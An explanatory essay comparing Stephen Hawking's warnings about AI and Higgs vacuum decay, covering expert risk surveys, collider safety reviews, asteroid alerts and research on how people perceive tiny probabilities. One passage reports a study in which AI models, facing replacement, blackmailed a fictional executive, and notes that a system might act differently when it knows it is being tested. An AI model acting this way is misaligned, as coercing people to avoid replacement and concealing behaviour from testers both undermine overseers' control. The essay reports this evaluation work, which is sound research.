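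Hawking was not an AI researcher, and CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, introduced his opinions on AI as musings beyond his expertise. Some of his admirers made the opposite mistake. The Washington Times told readers tempted to laugh at his AI warning that many people regarded him as the smartest man in the world. His skill in cosmology is as poor a reason to believe him about AI as the Higgs headlines are to dismiss him.

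### What Hawking and his co-authors knew

Vacuum decay, on the other hand, was a subject Hawking had worked on himself. In 1982 he and Ian Moss published *Supercooled phase transitions in the very early universe*, which described a way for the vacuum to change without the field tunnelling through the barrier. When space expands very fast, fields fluctuate strongly, and the fluctuations can lift the field across a whole region to the top of the barrier, from which it may roll down the other side. For a low barrier the main factor in the probability is e^(−B), with

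B = 8π^2 ΔV / (3H^4),

where ΔV is the height of the barrier (as an energy density) and H is the rate at which space expands, both in particle physicists' usual units. Doubling H makes B sixteen times smaller, so a decay that is hopelessly unlikely today might have been likely during inflation.

Wilczek had written about vacuum decay with Michael Turner in the same year, and Tegmark had done so with Nick Bostrom in 2005. The newspapers took the warning about AI seriously and found the one about vacuum decay ridiculous, but three of the four people who signed the *Independent* article had published on vacuum decay, and only Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was a specialist in AI.

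That makes Hawking an informed outsider on AI, and the case for concern never depended on him. The open letter was also signed by Russell, the founders of DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known researchers in machine learning. But signing it did not mean agreeing that AI might end humanity. Hinton has since come to fear that it might, while LeCun dismisses the idea.

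### How the two risks compare

The usual figures for the risk from AI come from surveys. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues wrote in late 2023 to everyone who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people, about 15%, replied. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within a century. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad. In 2021 Rob Bensinger surveyed 117 people working on long-term AI risk, of whom 44 replied. Their medians were 20% and 30% for two versions of the question. We should expect higher figures from this group, because people who already think the danger is large are more likely to enter the field.

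Both surveys are old for such a fast-moving field. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is more recent, but it covers only 111 AI experts, a non-random sample of people who agreed to take part. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the argument about survival and resources that Hawking borrowed from Omohundro.

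Under the Standard Model, the probability of vacuum decay is something like 10^-611 per century. Tegmark and Bostrom derived an upper limit of one in ten million per century without relying on the Standard Model, which makes it a fairer comparison. The AI researchers' estimate of 5% is half a million times larger than that limit. If they overestimated the danger a thousandfold, the risk from AI would still be 500 times the limit.

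Physicists calculate the decay rate from measured masses and a tested theory, but the AI figures are judgements. When Grace and colleagues asked a separate group of respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a human failure to control AI, the median was higher, at 10%. A single cause can't be more probable than all causes together, so at least some of these answers reflect the wording of the question. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that such estimates are based on neither a record of similar past events nor an established theory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expected AI to change society over decades, at the pace at which institutions can absorb it, and considered catastrophic loss of control speculative. Their objection is a good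 reason not to treat 5% as a measurement, but it doesn't justify assuming that the risk is zero.

People cannot affect spontaneous vacuum decay, but they decide what AI to build and how carefully, so petitioning makes sense only for AI. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), hosted by the Future of Life Institute, has more than 130,000 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Because people can act on AI warnings, the track record of those warnings is also harder to interpret. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster looks like a false alarm years later.

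The last difference is the evidence available beforehand. Vacuum decay would come without useful warning, but researchers can test AI systems before they become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and some of the results bear on what Hawking told Reddit. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic gave 16 models access to the email of a fictional firm. In one scenario, a model could read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the figure does not show how often the model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use. Good behaviour in such a test would not prove much either, since a capable system might recognize that it was being tested. Warning signs are possible with AI, but they may not be clear or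 early enough.

### Whether the Higgs story affected belief in AI risk

Nobody appears to have studied whether Hawking's Higgs remark changed how people received his warnings about AI. That would have required a survey of the same people before and after September 2014, or an experiment in which some participants read about the Higgs before reading Hawking on AI. The closest work is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about AI as a threat to human existence made participants more worried about that threat without making them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the simplest account of limited attention, in which one worry pushes out another. But all the texts were about AI, and the experiments did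 not test whether a speaker loses trust by warning of something remote.

The press kept covering Hawking after the Higgs story. The BBC interview made headlines three months later, and in October 2015 Tegmark wrote that the Reddit answers were "all over today's world news". BGR's 2026 list of Hawking's doomsday warnings still included AI and aliens, but not Higgs vacuum decay.

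## What is known about publicizing catastrophes of tiny probability

The calculated chance of vacuum decay this century, about 10^-611, is far smaller than the chance that the theory or argument behind the calculation is wrong. A public statement about the risk therefore has to address the possibility of such an error, which is known as model uncertainty.

### What a tiny probability means

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a standard formula:

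P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Here X is the catastrophe, A means "the argument is sound", and the vertical bar means "given that". A calculation gives only P(X|A). Suppose this is 10^-611 and the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. The case where the argument is sound then adds about 10^-611 to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds a thousandth of P(X|not A). Unless P(X|not A) is also extremely small, almost all the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, and refining the calculation from 10^-611 to 10^-900 would barely change the total.

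One in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one and ten biomedical papers per thousand would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers go unnoticed. Physicists may do better, but Baratella and colleagues found that earlier calculations of vacuum decay were off by a factor of a million.

The possibility of a flawed calculation does not make the risk large, because a flaw matters only if the true risk is higher than the calculated one. Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that estimates a risk at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, which is about a thousand times the published figure but still small.

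For vacuum decay, we do not have to guess P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the Standard Model calculation is flawed, because Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of one in ten million per century does not rely on the Standard Model. Multiplying that limit by a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw gives at most 10^-10 per century. The true figure may be zero, since undiscovered particles could also make the vacuum stable. Tegmark and Bostrom's argument might have a flaw too. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody can remove such doubt completely, but each independent argument reduces it, because all of them would have to fail.

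### What physicists believe

Stone, Saleh and colleagues published *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* in October 2025, reporting what they believe is the first structured survey of experts on the subject. They approached 105 researchers and received 20 replies, 17 of them from people who had published on vacuum decay. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6% chance that the vacuum is metastable.

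Few respondents held the average view. Seven answered between 70% and 95%, seven answered 10% or less, and six chose 50%, often to indicate that nobody can know. Most of those who explained their answers said that the Standard Model predicts metastability but is probably wrong or incomplete at the relevant energies. If so, one in a thousand is much too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw, and the upper limit on the risk rises towards Tegmark and Bostrom's one in ten million.

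Stone and colleagues also asked whether "arbitrarily advanced technology" could reliably induce decay, assuming that the vacuum is metastable. Eleven of the 20 answered zero, some of them arguing that any experiment capable of it would already have happened in nature. Five answered 90% or more, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow. The published mean of 18.8% does not fit the published breakdown, because those five answers, with one of 50% and one of 10%, would bring the mean above 25% even if everyone else had answered zero.

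The sample is too small and self-selected to represent physicists in general, and Stone and colleagues don't claim that it does. Some of those who declined feared that the media would use the results to suggest that present experiments are dangerous. Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear led some who did reply to give lower answers. A careless reporter could multiply the two published averages and present the result, about 9%, as the chance that scientists will destroy the universe. But the question was about unlimited technology, and respondents who thought decay possible generally expected causing it to be hard even for a civilization with the resources of a galaxy.

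### How people respond to tiny probabilities

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), asked people what they would pay to avoid an experiment that might end in a brief, painful but harmless electric shock. Other participants faced a possible $20 penalty instead. The median answers were:

| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
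| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The amount people would pay to avoid losing money rose almost in proportion to the probability, but the amount they would pay to avoid the shock hardly changed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein built on this result in *Probability Neglect* (2002), arguing that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people attend to how bad it is and give little weight to how unlikely it is. His own test, in which he asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water, gave weaker support. Making the risk ten times larger raised the average payment they offered by 173% when he described the cancer plainly and by 81% when he described it gruesomely, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

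Later evidence on the role of emotion is mixed. *A shocking experiment* (2007) reports that people choosing between lotteries with real shocks weighed probabilities much as they do for money. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many labs 2*, repeated another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, in which people chose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star, and would receive their choice either for certain or with a 1% chance. In the original, the kiss was more popular when the chance was small. This effect disappeared in the repeat, going from 0.74 standard deviations to −0.08, according to Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*. However, Makani et al. (2024) cite several laboratory studies that found poorer decisions about emotional outcomes. In one, Swiss students chose between drugs with unpleasant side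 effects and then between sums of money that each had judged equally bad.

There is better evidence that people struggle to tell very small probabilities apart, and this difficulty doesn't depend on emotion. Sunstein describes a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people offered, on average, the same premium to insure against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. But people can also dismiss a small risk entirely. When researchers put the chance of dying in a car accident at 0.00000025 per trip, 90% of respondents said they would not wear a seat belt. People thus seem to class small risks as either "safe" or "unsafe", and presenting a risk differently can change how they class it.

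The wording of a probability has some effect on how large it seems. In 2011 Stefania Pighin and colleagues found that people judge "1 in 200" to be a bigger chance than "5 in 1,000", though they are equal. In 2014 Miroslav Sirota and colleagues confirmed the effect but found it small. Comparing a risk with familiar ones seems to help more. In experiments that Sunstein reviews, people who read about nuclear waste felt more threatened than people who read about radon, a natural radioactive gas, even when the risk was identical. The difference was about as large as the effect of changing the risk 4,000-fold. Comparisons with familiar risks reduced this to the equivalent of a 2,000-fold change, and the researchers concluded that such comparisons work best when they come from a trusted, neutral source.

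Sunstein cites studies in which discussing a remote risk made people more concerned about it, even when most of the discussion consisted of trustworthy assurances that the danger was tiny.

None of these experiments used a probability below one in ten million or a catastrophe that would kill everyone at once and painlessly, so they are better evidence about how people interpret small probabilities than about how much vacuum decay frightens them.

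### The collider scares

Physicists had already learned that reassuring the public can easily backfire. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides the nuclei of heavy atoms such as gold, and some people feared that it would make a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Wilczek publicly dismissed that idea but then mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collider might produce strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks, and a stable one with a negative charge might convert everything it touched into strange matter. He called such a disaster "not plausible", but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports a surge of media inquiries after his comment.

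Brookhaven's director commissioned a review from four physicists, including Wilczek. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (2000), Jaffe, Busza and colleagues assessed the risk of vacuum decay by comparing the roughly 2 × 10^11 collisions planned for RHIC with about 10^47 similar collisions between cosmic rays in our past. None of those had destroyed the vacuum, so the physicists put the chance that RHIC would do so below 2 × 10^-36. For strangelets they relied mainly on theory, supported by the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic rays.

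The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected to using such upper limits on risk as reassurance. A limit of this kind means only that a larger risk would probably have left visible traces, and the true risk may be zero. But anyone who offers the limit alone as proof of safety should be willing to proceed even if the risk were that high. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, had limited the strangelet risk to 2 × 10^-8 over ten years. With six billion people on Earth, a risk that high would mean 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called this multiplication "absurd".

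Kent then looked for a better standard. British rules for radioactive waste did not accept more than a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing about five people. The same standard allows a yearly risk of about 10^-15 of killing everyone alive.

In their first version, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that some of their weaker limits, including one of about one in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent complained, and added that they did not attempt to decide what risk was acceptable. By Kent's account, the US government had authorized the experiment partly on the basis of the first version, and Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to it in April 2003.

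Kent's calculation barely weakens the limit on vacuum decay, because a probability of 2 × 10^-36 allows only about 10^-26 expected deaths. In 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a different fault, that the limit relied on our own survival as evidence. Their corrected limit for accelerators was 10^-12 a year, which allows less than one expected death in a century but is still a thousand times Kent's stricter standard. RHIC had been running for five years when they corrected the argument. Ord and colleagues treat this as a real example of a flawed safety argument that experts had accepted.

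The LHC faced similar fears before it started in 2008. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes of collisions on Earth, and found "no basis for any conceivable threat". (The Sunday Times quoted the same John Ellis in 2014.) On vacuum bubbles, however, the paper again inferred safety from the universe's survival, although Tegmark and Bostrom had explained the flaw in that inference three years earlier.

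Ord and colleagues were more impressed by the separate case against a black hole disaster, which had three arguments. The black holes should evaporate. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and the ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside Earth long ago. If they were somehow both stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars would limit how fast they could grow. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail. Even so, Ord and colleagues thought the safety report should not be the final word.

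Protons first circulated in the LHC on 10 September 2008. CERN Courier's *The day the world switched on to particle physics* (2018) put the audience at over a billion. Roger Highfield, then science editor of The Telegraph, thought the black-hole story had taken the coverage "to a whole new level", with front-page headlines about whether the world would end that Wednesday. No collisions were planned that day, and the protons had less energy than those already circulating at Fermilab.

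Some people were seriously frightened. The New York Sun's *Scientists Get Death Threats Over Big Bang Experiment* described threatening emails and many calls from worried people, and Discover, citing The Telegraph, reported tearful requests to stop the project. Opponents also went to court in Hawaii and applied to the European Court of Human Rights, as Tan recounts in a law review article. According to a Reuters report in Dawn (2008), a 16-year-old girl in India took her own life. Her father said that doomsday predictions on television had distressed her, but his account does not establish that they caused her death.

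### Asteroid warnings

Astronomers face a similar problem more often and have a fixed procedure for it. In March 1998 they announced that the asteroid 1997 XF11 might come dangerously close to Earth in 2028, then withdrew the warning a day later. The following year they adopted the Torino scale, devised by Richard Binzel of MIT, which combines the probability of an impact and its energy into a single number from 0 to 10. A rating of 0 means the chance of an impact is zero or "effectively zero". In 2005 they softened the wording for levels 2 to 4, replacing "concern" with "attention by astronomers".

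The scale had its most public test with 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 60 metres across that a telescope in Chile discovered in December 2024. By late January 2025 its chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%, which put it at level 3, and the International Asteroid Warning Network issued a notice. NASA and the European Space Agency updated their published estimates as new observations came in. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell to about 0.004% within a week, which returned the asteroid to level 0.

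Astronomers should expect this rise before the fall even if the asteroid is going to miss, though it can look like a mistake. Suppose the asteroid might cross Earth's orbit anywhere along a stretch of a million kilometres. Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide and covers 1.3% of that stretch. If better measurements halve the stretch and Earth is still inside it, the chance of impact doubles to 2.6%. Further measurements then usually exclude Earth, and the chance falls sharply. The Torino description of level 3 states that new observations will most likely bring the rating down to zero.

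Asteroids are much easier to warn the public about than vacuum decay. An asteroid warning comes with a date, later observations show whether the object will hit, and governments could evacuate a region or try to deflect it. None of this is possible for a vacuum decay bubble, which would expand at nearly the speed of light. Vacuum decay would rate zero on a scale like the Torino scale.

### Whether to speak openly

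Kent favored openness for the sake of trust. If scientists argue that an experiment is safe without a standard agreed beforehand, he wrote, the public may reasonably suspect a public relations exercise. He wanted the limits on risk set in advance, with advice from experts who had no stake in the experiment. The studies of reassurance suggest that openness can increase concern, but they measured how people felt after a discussion. Kent was writing about whether people would believe scientists years later, so both may be right.

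A stronger argument is that outsiders can check the reasoning. Hut and Rees published their question about vacuum decay in 1983, and Brookhaven's reviewers used their answer some sixteen years later. Kent, and then Tegmark and Bostrom, found faults in the reasoning because it was in print. This argument supports publication more than publicity, since none of these people needed a newspaper story to do their work. But public concern prompted the Brookhaven review. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends a general rule that the larger the possible harm, the less evidence a warning should need to get a hearing. One objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster. Part of the answer is to consider who is raising the concern.

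There is also some evidence that frightening stories draw people to science. McGill University's *Scientists start world's largest particle collider* (2008) reported that fears about the LHC had spurred huge interest in physics, and CERN Courier later wrote that applications for physics degrees in Britain rose sharply around that time. The size of the machine and the search for the Higgs boson also attracted attention, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from fears about black holes.

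*Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), also by Sunstein, supports restraint by treating public fear as a harm in itself, even when the fear is unjustified. The calls to CERN show that this harm is real. But broadcasters ran the doomsday predictions even though CERN had issued reassurances, so silence from the physicists would have left the subject to the broadcasters.

Repeated alarms might also make people less likely to heed later ones. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with higher rates of false alarms, presumably because residents had stopped taking shelter. Unlike tornado warnings, stories about the Higgs field don't require people to act, and it is unknown whether they also weaken people's response to warnings that matter.

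The fear that publicity will damage research has less support. The lawsuits and threats did not stop the LHC. The clearest harm to research came when some physicists declined to answer Stone and colleagues for fear of the headlines.

This evidence supports a few practical rules, although nobody has tested them on a subject like vacuum decay. The timescale belongs in the first sentence, because people can dismiss a remote risk if they learn how remote it is. A comparison will probably work better than an exponent, because most readers can't tell one tiny number from another. A writer on Higgs vacuum decay could begin, "Empty space may be unstable, but the expected wait is vastly longer than the age of the universe." The writer should then say whether anyone can do anything about it.

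Anyone who gives readers a number should also say whether it is an estimate or an upper limit, and which theory it depends on. Wilczek's experience suggests that a scientist who is reassuring people about one remote catastrophe should be cautious about mentioning another.
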